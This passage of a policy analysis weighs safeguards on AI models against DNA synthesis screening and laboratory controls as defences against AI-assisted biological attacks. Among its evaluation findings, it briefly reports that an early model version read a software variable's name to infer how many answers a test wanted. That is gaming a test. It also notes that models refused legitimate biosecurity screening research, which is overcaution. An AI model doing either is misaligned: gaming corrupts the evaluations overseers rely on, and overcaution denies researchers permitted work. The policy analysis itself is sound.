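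OpenAI's finding on Astra depends on its choice of tests and cutoffs. Astra passed three of the four tests for High, but OpenAI is considering retiring two of those because they may have become too easy. Astra stayed below the cutoff on all four tests for Critical, usually by a wide margin. Its best score for predicting which bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of which mammals was 0.45, and the cutoff was 0.75. OpenAI says such cutoffs are difficult to set, and it consulted 14 outside experts on three of the four tests. In another test, now retired, early versions of the model used the name of a software variable to work out how many correct answers to look for.

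Developers can also revise the levels themselves. CB-2 used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording seems to set a higher threshold.

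### What outsiders have checked

SecureBio's work on Astra is the most useful outside check because it covers both the model's abilities and its refusals. Astra scored 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test when SecureBio left out the questions it refused, close to the 55.8% OpenAI measured. Four private companies that had more information than ordinary users also tried to get past Astra's safeguards, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's leadership based its decision on the full safeguards report, which isn't public.

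Anthropic's judgment on Mythos 5.1 has had less scrutiny. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees, from the public evidence, that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2. Anthropic gave third parties a version of the model to test for other dangers but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk. The reviewers say Anthropic's finding relies heavily on the opinions of experts, possibly fewer than ten. They also suspect that one automated test understated the model's ability because, by their estimate, the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources.

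The reviewers want more experts, new automated tests, and independent assessors with access to the unpublished data. Outside funders could help by paying for these with grants, while developers pay for their own classifiers.

None of these checks measures how much of the AI-added risk the safeguards remove, so the 30% effectiveness in the earlier example is still an invented number.

### The case for acting on AI developers

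Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and a change by one of them reaches many people at once. OpenAI claims more than 900 million users a week. A developer can also adjust a classifier quickly and on its own authority, whereas mandatory screening of DNA orders needs an act of Congress. If the classifier works, it stops the attempt before the attacker has any material.

Developers may also be the only ones who can see intent. A DNA supplier sees an order and a customer, while a chatbot's developer may have weeks of questions from the same person. OpenAI looks for patterns that escalate toward harm. Moulange points out that terrorist groups that tried to make biological weapons made basic mistakes, some of which AI could help a group avoid today. A group like that would have good reason to ask a chatbot many questions.

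This visibility reduces users' privacy somewhat. According to thezvi, customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to use Fable 5. Anthropic says a new system introduced with Fable 5.1 gives business customers complete privacy. A developer that retains less data may find it harder to connect suspicious requests made weeks apart.

Model safeguards can also complement later controls, such as DNA screening, by keeping models from helping people evade them. The version of Astra without refusals set a record, by a very small margin, on SecureBio's test of evading DNA screening, although expert reviewers were unsure whether its best answer would work in practice.

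### How long the safeguards last

All of this applies only to models that a developer still controls. With an open-weight model, users can even undo the refusal training. So a closed model's safeguards protect people only until an open-weight model can give the same help.

A simple case shows the effect of that lag. In the earlier example, AI added 4 in 1,000 to the yearly risk. Suppose this added risk built up steadily over four years, every closed model has perfect safeguards, and attackers can switch to open-weight models without difficulty. Attackers then have the capabilities that closed models had one lag earlier, so the safeguards remove only the risk added since then.

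| Lag of open-weight models | Risk removed per 1,000 per year | Share of AI-added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25 | 6% |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 13% |
| 12 months | 1.0 | 25% |

The lag would have to be more than 14 months for the safeguards to remove the 1.2 assumed in the example. If AI's contribution to the risk stopped growing, the safeguards would remove no risk once the open-weight models caught up.

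The simple case is too pessimistic in one respect, because not every attacker will switch to an open-weight model. Large open-weight models need expensive hardware or a hosting company, which could do some monitoring of its own, and an unskilled attacker may just use the most popular chatbot. The relevant lag is also how far open-weight models trail in biological help specifically. They could be further behind on laboratory troubleshooting than on general tests, or less far behind.

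The spread of developers across countries makes the lag harder to control. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven developers, two of them Chinese, in July 2025. It listed more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and none for DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model from China. US rules can't require DeepSeek to test its models, and refusals by US companies will do little to restrain a government that can run its own models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a biological assessment, so testing has spread beyond the companies best known for it. But attackers can still choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards.

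### What a delay buys

Temporary protection can still save many lives. Righetti estimates that if AI crosses the threshold, lone attackers would cause about 12,000 more deaths a year on average. Preventing all of those deaths for six months would save about 6,000 lives, and preventing 30% of them over the same period would save about 1,800.

That assumes the attacks never happen. If the same people wait for an open-weight model, the delay saves lives only if someone has added another defense by the time they try. The later lever in the earlier example stops 36% of attacks, so if it came into use during those six months, it would save about 2,200 of the 6,000 lives.

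OpenAI makes a similar argument in its biodefense plan. It expects biological capabilities to keep spreading and wants trusted partners to build defenses "before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm". The plan mentions synthesis screening, respiratory protection and clean air, but sets no budget or deadline for any of them.

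## Assessing DNA synthesis screening

Synthesis screening is the closest real equivalent of the later lever in the earlier example. It applies when someone turns a DNA sequence into physical material, so it can stop an attacker whether the help came from a closed chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook. Governments can require a practice that some suppliers have followed voluntarily since the late 2000s.

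### How suppliers check orders and customers

A customer orders DNA by sending a supplier the sequence as text. Screening software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, it compares both the DNA and the protein the DNA would produce. The software flags the order if the closest match is a sequence of concern, which is a stretch of genetic material linked to something dangerous. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes screening as a rule-out test, meant to establish with high confidence that an order is harmless, but in practice it can rule out only known dangers and their close variants.

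Suppliers check customers in two stages, as described in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026). When someone opens an account, the supplier compares their name with watchlists and confirms their institution, email address and research purpose. If software later flags an order, staff look for evidence of a legitimate need, such as publications or patents on related work. A reviewer then ships the order, rejects it, or asks for documents such as a grant award or a biosafety approval.

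People who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests often need sequences from dangerous pathogens, so a flag doesn't mean that the customer is suspicious. The provider ultimately has to judge the customer and the project, and an insider at a respected laboratory will probably pass.

Benchtop synthesizers take the supplier out of this process because a laboratory that owns one can print DNA itself. The manufacturer can check the buyer at sale, but nobody outside the laboratory sees the later sequences unless the machine must get permission before each job. New US rules require this permission step on machines that federally funded laboratories buy. The rules don't cover the many machines already in use, which worries Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, adds that the US government encourages manufacturers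 to offer trade-ins or buybacks but doesn't require it.

### Which threats pass through a DNA order

A skilled laboratory can make some pathogens from synthetic DNA without a living sample. Scientists did this with poliovirus in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*) and later with the 1918 influenza virus. Screening matters most for pathogens that an attacker can't easily get any other way, including extinct viruses and new designs. Almost all of the risk from AI-designed genomes depends on some form of synthesis.

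Other threats don't need DNA synthesis. An attacker could steal a sample or collect one from nature, and an accident can involve stocks that a laboratory has held for years. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* mentions the accidental release of anthrax from a military program that killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, but a contagious pathogen could be released in the same way, and screening would not prevent it. Gronvall also notes that researchers can alter existing DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. States can also make their own DNA instead of ordering it.

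Screening therefore covers most of the AI-added share if AI mainly helps people rebuild or design viruses, but much less if it mainly helps them grow and handle natural pathogens. The 90% in the earlier example was invented, and the real figure could be well below it.

Coverage also depends on how many suppliers screen. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. This count probably overstates the gap. Some suppliers may screen without publicizing it, and the largest ones, which handle far more orders than the rest, commonly screened by 2024. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that screening by small suppliers was inconsistent.

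China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. The United States matters more as a buyer, with 30% to 40% of worldwide purchases. These figures don't measure how many suppliers in each country screen orders. Two large Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the industry consortium and attest that they follow its standards.

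*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) lists the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the 90% refers to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order, and an attacker who picked a supplier at random would get past screening about 28% of the time. An attacker who knew which suppliers don't screen could avoid screening entirely, so a third target is to keep attackers from easily finding that out.

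### The US policy of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued NSTM-6, a national policy on synthesis screening, 15 months after the deadline set by an executive order from President Trump. It replaces a 2024 framework that relied on suppliers' own statements of compliance.

According to NTI, NSTM-6 requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. The requirements take effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027. Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of a DNA sequence, with a screening service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The 2024 framework started with a threshold of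 200 nucleotides and would have lowered it to 50 in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

A benchtop machine must reject any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. Screening services will also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. These reports could make screening more effective than its detection rate suggests, because an attacker who fails with one supplier may face an investigation before trying the next.

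The penalties give universities a reason to supervise purchases. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which could lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for it for up to five years. A false claim of compliance can also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

But NSTM-6 does not bind people without federal funding, which leaves out an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens. The gap is probably much wider for deliberate attacks, since someone planning one alone is unlikely to hold a federal grant. The policy affects such a person only if their supplier applies the same checks to everyone. NTI notes that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may do so, although nothing requires it, and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost.

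Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* that the policy would make misuse harder, but he finds some of its wording vague and thinks the 50-nucleotide threshold leaves a gap. NIST may also lack the resources to carry out the policy. It has to write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test both screening services and suppliers, all subject to available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change real progress but doubted that the money would arrive in time.

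### The bills in Congress

In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would cover the whole U.S. market.

| | NSTM-6 | S. 3741, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Anyone selling synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, including resellers |
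| Which sequences | Orders of 50 nucleotides or more | A list that the Commerce Department would draw up |
| Who checks compliance | NIST, through verification and simulated attacks | A Commerce system with audits and simulated attacks at random intervals |
| Main penalty | Loss of federal funding, for up to five years | Damages of up to $500,000 for a person or $750,000 for a company |
| Review | At least every four years | At least every two years |

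Each supplier sees only its own orders, a weakness that none can fix alone. S. 3741 would also let suppliers send information about possible sequences of concern to a shared system that protects customers' privacy and looks for patterns across companies. To limit the burden on research, the bill would allow faster reviews for established institutions and exemptions from customer checks for clearly harmless products. Its sponsors call screening a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader biosecurity strategy.

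The bill would not cover a company that sold only to customers abroad, even if it were based in the United States. NTI wants the final law to require the same checks for sales to foreign customers.

The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. ChinaTalk describes a House bill from August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan, apparently the same one, as narrower than the Senate's. Neither bill had become law by November 12, 2026, when NTI asked the sponsors to combine them and aim to enact the result early in the next Congress. Bills that haven't passed when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

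Legislators in California and New York have introduced their own screening bills. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier, welcomes California's effort but argues that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he asks for a national law instead.

### Rules in other countries

The European Union is considering the broadest mandate. The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. National authorities would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. For any company with revenue above $15 million, that limit is higher than the $750,000 maximum in S. 3741.

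The United Kingdom published screening guidance in 2024, but compliance is voluntary. A New Zealand bill that would make screening mandatory has stalled because of a dispute over its rules on genetic modification. China has no national screening policy, although its largest suppliers take part in the industry's voluntary scheme.

A US law could affect foreign suppliers, who would have to comply to keep their American customers. Mehta and Hopkins think it could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. But an attacker could use a supplier the law doesn't reach, so covering half of the orders could remove much less than half of the risk. ChinaTalk raises the same problem and proposes adding synthesis screening to the agenda of the US–China talks on AI. It argues that the two countries could agree on screening relatively easily, since screening would require little of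 AI developers in either one.

### What screening costs and who pays

Most of the cost of screening comes from checking customers. Acelas and colleagues cite estimates for orders longer than 200 base pairs, the paired letters of double-stranded DNA. Checking the sequence costs about £0.10 per order, and checking the customer costs about £0.95. If the software flags an order, these costs rise to £0.53 for the sequence and £73 for the customer.

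If flagged orders account for the entire £0.95, suppliers must be flagging about one order in 77, and the number of flags largely determines the cost. *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening* found that flagging sequences of concern beyond those of officially listed agents, as updated US guidance recommended, produced 4.5 times as many flags in one dataset. At the same cost per flag, customer checks would rise to an average of about £4.30 per order. The contents of NIST's list will therefore affect suppliers' costs as well as attackers' chances of success.

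AI could make the customer check cheaper. Acelas and colleagues gave five language models and two human experts the profiles of 41 researchers, each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. The screeners had to verify affiliations and email addresses, look for sanctions, and find relevant earlier work. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to specialized databases, correctly decided whether to raise a concern in 90.2% of its checks, compared with 89.0% for the experts. Screening with the model cost $1.18 per customer, including a human review of its findings, while human screening cost $14.04.

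These savings apply to the first round of research on a customer. The $14.04 excludes later correspondence and verification of new documents, which may be one reason it is so far below £73. The test also used real scientists whom the researchers had found through publications, patents and news reports. Some of them deserved a flag because they had no background that would explain their order or worked at institutions under US sanctions. But none were impostors with carefully prepared false identities, who may be the customers who matter most.

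Suppliers pay for screening at first and may recover some of the cost through their prices. Customers also face delays. Universities will need more of their biosafety officers' time under NSTM-6, as Esvelt warned, and taxpayers will pay for NIST's work. A foundation doesn't normally pay for routine checks. It might spend its next dollar on tests of screening software, cheaper tools for small suppliers, or work on a law, and the cost per order is a poor guide to the return on any of these.

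Gammack argues that the voluntary system rewards companies that skip screening. A responsible supplier pays for the checks, delays some orders and occasionally turns a customer away, so a less careful supplier may win the sale. The cost estimates suggest that the incentive to skip screening is small on ordinary orders, where skipping both checks saves about £1, and strongest on flagged orders, which most need checking. Skipping the checks on a flagged order saves more than £70, avoids a delay and keeps revenue that a careful rival might refuse.

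A mandate would remove much of this incentive, but it could also favor large companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over more orders. Mehta and Hopkins consider this a real risk and propose expanding the market for independent screening services, so that small suppliers could buy screening instead of building their own systems.

### Keeping up with AI design

In computer tests, suppliers' screening software detected fewer threats when AI had redesigned the sequences, and updated tools restored much of the lost detection, according to Hindustan Times and Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. The researchers who found the problem did not show that the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies released fixes before *Science* published the finding in October 2025.

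The quick repair is encouraging, but the tool will need further updates as design software improves. Hindustan Times points out that somebody has to fund the updates, test them and make sure suppliers install them. Governments also need a way to change the rules between formal reviews, which could be two or four years apart. S. 3741 would let officials provisionally add a sequence to the list through a faster procedure.

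Even when well maintained, software that looks for resemblance can miss a dangerous sequence, because two proteins can look quite different and do the same thing. It can also flag a harmless sequence that resembles part of a dangerous organism, because most of a pathogen's genes aren't what makes it dangerous. Screening by function would address both problems by predicting what a sequence does, whatever organism it came from.

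The US government was already moving in this direction. The 2024 framework would have required suppliers, from October 13, 2026, to screen for sequences known to contribute to toxicity or disease, even when they came from unlisted organisms. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the government still hadn't issued the promised guidance eleven days before that date. NIST will now maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for deciding what belongs on it. S. 3741 would direct NIST to research and build prototype models that predict function from sequence.

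Such predictions are hard to validate. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that laboratory evidence exists for only some of the redesigned proteins that computer models predict will keep their function, and a supplier can't test every suspicious order in a laboratory. Honest customers face more £73 reviews if the model flags too many orders, and suppliers may trust a clearance that they shouldn't if it flags too few. Function-based screening could reduce false alarms about harmless genes from listed organisms, but it would also flag genes from unlisted organisms, so its net effect on cost is uncertain.

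Screening for dangerous functions may also conflict with controls on AI training data. A model that recognizes these functions probably needs examples of them, and some people want to keep those examples out of AI training. The two policies are compatible if vetted screening companies and NIST can use data that ordinary developers can't. They would then have to protect the resulting model, because a good predictor of dangerous functions could also help an attacker.

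Watermarking, the approach of SynthID Bio, would add information about where a design came from. An AI design tool would leave a detectable pattern in the sequences it generates, and a supplier's software would check orders for that pattern. Finding it could prompt a closer look at an unfamiliar sequence, or help investigators trace a design to the tool that produced it. If the tool's developer kept records of its users, investigators might also trace the user.

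A watermark can't show whether a sequence is dangerous, and most marked designs would presumably be harmless. A missing watermark would show even less, since the sequence could come from nature or from a tool that doesn't add watermarks. Developers of open-source design tools also can't add watermarking to copies people already have. Watermarking is therefore better suited to supporting the sequence and customer checks than to replacing either.

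### How much AI expertise screening needs

Much of the work to improve DNA synthesis screening requires little knowledge of AI. Legislators can extend the rules to private buyers, suppliers can verify customers and keep records, and manufacturers can build machines that require authorization. These measures would improve coverage, the weakest part of current US screening policy, and would help even against an attacker who never used AI.

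To detect new designs, however, the people who maintain screening software need to know what current design tools can produce, preferably before those tools are widely available. They also need to build and test models that predict a sequence's function. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* argues that screening will probably have to use the same AI technology that threatens to undermine it. Without that expertise, screening could remain effective against copies of known pathogens but become less effective against new designs, the part of the risk most clearly due to AI.

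AI developers could help by giving screening companies early access to new models and permission to use them for screening. The models' safeguards can currently block this use. Acelas and colleagues had to exclude several OpenAI and Anthropic models from their study of customer checks because the models often refused the task on biosecurity grounds.

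## Assessing controls on laboratory work

The value of laboratory controls depends partly on how hard it is for an attacker who has obtained DNA to turn it into a working pathogen. If the work takes skills few people have, most novices will fail whatever regulators do, and the remaining danger comes mainly from trained people, many of whom work in laboratories that are already supervised. If AI can supply the skill, more people could do the work without supervision.

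### What novices achieved with AI

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants received goals but no instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

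The main measure was whether people completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, the tasks model the central steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added later, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have somewhat reduced novices' chances of success or more than doubled them.

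The trial couldn't settle this because only nine people finished the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Even so, the result counts against a very large effect. A standard calculation from the nine completions gives an upper limit of about seven percentage points for AI's benefit. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, assumed a ten-point rise among people with science or engineering degrees when estimating the risk from lone attackers. Mid-2025 models probably didn't produce a rise that large among novices, at least within eight weeks.

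Today's models might help more than the ones tested in the trial. Developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The participants may also have got less help from the models than a determined attacker would, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do.

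### Why written tests suggest a larger effect

Before the trial, much of the concern about novices was based on written questions. The best known are in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, on which the leading models score more than twice as high as virologists. A typical question describes an experiment that went wrong, often with a photograph, and lists up to ten statements about it. To get the mark, the test-taker must pick every correct statement and no others.

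Human experts answered only questions in their own areas. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI or a colleague. The experts averaged about 22% under strict marking, which gives no credit to someone who gets nine statements out of ten right. Difficulty in reading the photographs doesn't explain the low scores. On the 107 questions without images, experts scored 21.1%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

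In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists. Richard Moulange told 80,000 Hours that even teams of experts, at about 40%, scored below the best models. Scores have since risen to about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and slightly higher for Astra. Moulange thinks these results refute the claim that tacit knowledge will always keep novices out. He concedes that a written test can't cover physical skills such as handling a pipette.

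Part of the gap between the tests and the trial appears before any laboratory work begins. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer tasks as novices with only the internet, but the models often did better alone than when novices used them. A novice may not know what to ask next, or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, provides evidence that AI helps novices with laboratory work. It reports that novices in the institute's internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The randomized trial by Hong and colleagues found no such link between use and success in growing cells. The institute hasn't published enough about its studies to show how novices would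 have done without AI, so the trial deserves more weight for the models it covered.

The trial doesn't entirely support the view that hands-on skill is the main barrier, though. People usually learn to keep cells sterile and judge their health by working beside someone experienced, so the researchers expected novices to find this difficult. More than half of the novices without AI managed it anyway, which somewhat supports Brent and McKelvey's view that developers overrate tacit knowledge. YouTube may have helped, since both groups rated it their most useful resource.

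Assembling DNA was harder, and the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. The UK AI Security Institute also found that models released up to October 2025 struggled to design these assemblies from start to finish. The mistakes in the trial were failures of knowledge and analysis, which newer models could correct even if people's manual skills didn't improve, so repeating the trial with current models could produce quite different results.

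### Trained people may gain more

AI may help people with some training more than it helps novices. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can judge a model's suggestions, ignore the bad ones and ask precise follow-up questions. Moulange compares this with programming, where AI tools help software engineers more than people who have never written code. On his account, novices often fail even with help and the most capable state programs need little help, so people in between, such as a scientist with a doctorate in a related field, benefit most.

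Moulange cites Anthropic's own tests as early support. In small samples, biologists with PhDs did no better with a model from early 2025 than without it, but they did much better with Claude Opus 4.5, released late that year. No comparable laboratory trial with trained biologists seems to have been published. METR wants researchers to start developing such trials now because expert teams are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define.

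If Moulange is right, the trial measured the group for whom AI matters least. That would strengthen the case for laboratory controls, because trained people are more likely to work under an employer and a safety officer, in a place that records who handled what.

### How forecasters responded

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it.

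Respondents also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That is a small change for such a large forecasting error, which suggests that respondents based their view of the risk only partly on novices' laboratory skill. Their answers to a hypothetical question also suggest this. If a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate would be 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in success would roughly double the estimated risk. In a simple model, about a third of the original 0.3% would rise in proportion to novices' success, and the rest, which could include the risk from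 accidents, experts and states, would stay the same. Survey medians don't divide this neatly, but the rough proportion is a useful guide to how much of the risk novice trials can address.

The respondents expected slow progress. They forecast that 7% of novices using AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the study, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI's scores on written tests have tended to improve faster than such forecasts predicted.

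Repeating the trial would be fairly cheap. The original cost $1.9 million, and METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, which would cost under $4 million a year at the same price. It considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since a team of four spent more than a year on the first trial. Another trial may be one of the better purchases for a funder choosing between controls on AI models and controls on laboratories, because the result would directly inform that choice.

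### Oversight of facilities and staff

The trial's organizers gave participants an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants practiced the steps as separate tasks. A real attacker would have to find or build a workplace, obtain supplies and carry one step's product into the next. Controls on facilities, staff, customers and equipment are all meant to make this harder.

| Control | Status in the United States | Who enforces it |
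|---|---|---|
| Registration of laboratories that hold listed pathogens, with checks on staff | In force | Health and agriculture agencies, with the FBI |
| Review of risky experiments | Policy for federally funded research; proposals to extend it | Funding agencies and research institutions |
| Customer checks by contract and automated laboratories | Mostly voluntary | The laboratories themselves |
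| Tracking of key equipment | Rules for a few types | Agencies responsible for export controls and DNA synthesis |
| Biosafety assurance as a condition of AI access | Proposal | AI developers |

The strongest existing rules come from the Federal Select Agent Program. A laboratory that wants to hold a listed pathogen must register and accept inspections, and staff need security clearance before they can handle it. These rules cover private companies as well as universities. They address the accidental release and theft of stocks a laboratory already holds, which synthesis screening mostly misses.

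These controls work less well against trusted insiders. Moulange's example of a highly capable individual is Bruce Ivins, a specialist at a leading US biodefense laboratory. Investigators blamed him for the 2001 anthrax letters but never proved the case in court. Staff checks can exclude people with a known history of violence or instability, but not everyone who becomes dangerous after years of legitimate work. A list of pathogens, like a list of DNA sequences, may not include a new design.

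A company that pays for its own research can avoid a federal review that a university scientist would face for the same experiment. The Center for Health Security (2025) proposed that Congress extend federal oversight of dual-use research, meaning research that others could misuse, to the private sector and to work done entirely on computers. This would improve coverage at modest public expense, but companies would face delays, and reviewers would need to understand AI design tools to judge the computer work.

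AI may also make accidents more common, even if it never helps an attacker. In *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, expects AI to increase the amount of biological work and the number of people attempting it. It is especially concerned about poorly funded laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers who mean no harm but lack safety training. If the number of risky experiments doubled and the accident rate per experiment stayed the same, accidents would double. Controls on AI models would do little to prevent these accidents, since the users would be honest and their requests mostly legitimate. The added accident risk also falls outside the AI-added share, which counts only help to attackers.

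GovAI proposes a central registry of accidents and near misses involving AI, built on existing reporting systems. It also wants insurers, grant-makers and investors to consider safety standards before they commit money. Insurers and investors could influence companies that federal funding rules don't cover, without waiting for Congress. A foundation could pay to design the registry or write the standards, but laboratories and governments would still have to pay for routine inspection and training.

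### Checking customers and tracking equipment

A person without laboratory skills can hire someone who has them. Contract laboratories run experiments for customers, and cloud laboratories do so with robots. No general US law seems to require either kind to check its customers as certified DNA suppliers must. Many probably make some checks anyway, to protect their staff and reputation.

Such a laboratory is well placed to notice trouble because, unlike a DNA supplier, it sees the planned experiment and its results. But a laboratory that handles only part of a project may not recognize its overall purpose, so a shared standard would need to cover what customers must explain as well as who they are. There are far fewer facilities than customers, so writing and testing such a standard looks like a reasonable use of philanthropic money. Its effect is uncertain because nobody knows how many attackers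 would use these services.

Tracking equipment is harder to justify as a general measure. The trial's participants used the ordinary equipment of a moderately secure biology laboratory, which universities, hospitals and companies routinely buy. Recording every sale would produce a very long list of honest buyers and miss the equipment already in use. Tracking makes more sense for specialized machines with few makers. The new permission requirement for benchtop DNA synthesizers follows this approach. Export controls also cover some equipment for producing biological material in quantity, but they are aimed mainly at foreign governments and large organizations, for whom equipment is more likely to be the limiting factor.

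### Biosafety as a condition of access to AI

GovAI's most distinctive proposal uses access to AI to improve laboratory safety. Anyone who wanted to use a model with high-risk biological capabilities would first have to show a biosafety certificate or other assurance that their laboratory works safely. The same condition would apply to other controlled tools that pose biological risks. These could include design tools, to which Carter proposes restricting access in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*.

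The developer would enforce the condition by withholding the model. Biosafety specialists would have to set the standard and inspect the laboratory, because an AI company has no particular expertise in judging whether a freezer is secure or whether staff know how to handle a spill.

The extra cost could be small for institutions that already have safety officers. OpenAI and Anthropic already vet users for their least restricted biology models, so they would be adding a requirement to an existing process. The proposal could also reach privately funded laboratories that no federal policy covers, if they want the models enough to comply. Laboratories should have more reason to comply as the models become more useful to scientists, whereas most of the controls considered so far weaken as AI improves.

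But the condition applies only to people who ask for restricted access. A careless laboratory could continue with a public model or an open-weight one, and a hobbyist who can't afford certification may have to. GovAI worries most about the safety of these groups, so the proposal would probably need to come with cheap training and certification. Certifying that a laboratory works safely also reveals little about what its staff intend. GovAI describes biosafety as a foundation for other defenses and doesn't offer it as a substitute for measures against deliberate attacks.

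### What automation could change

Automation could weaken the barrier that stopped most novices in the trial. Language models can already write some of the instructions that laboratory robots follow. In validation experiments, a robot correctly assembled DNA by running scripts written by OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini-high. SecureBio later tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of tasks that included writing code for a laboratory robot, and the model performed strongly across the set.

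Robots handle some parts of a laboratory workflow much better than others. They are well suited to moving measured amounts of liquid. Keeping cells healthy for weeks and noticing when something looks wrong have depended more on people, although the UK AI Security Institute found in mid-2025 that AI models had begun to outperform experts at diagnosing laboratory problems from images.

Automation might also make supervision easier by moving work into a few large facilities. A cloud laboratory can check each customer, record every step and stop an experiment. GovAI wants physical containment standards for self-driving laboratories, where AI helps choose and run the experiments. These standards would include conditions under which the system must halt for human review.

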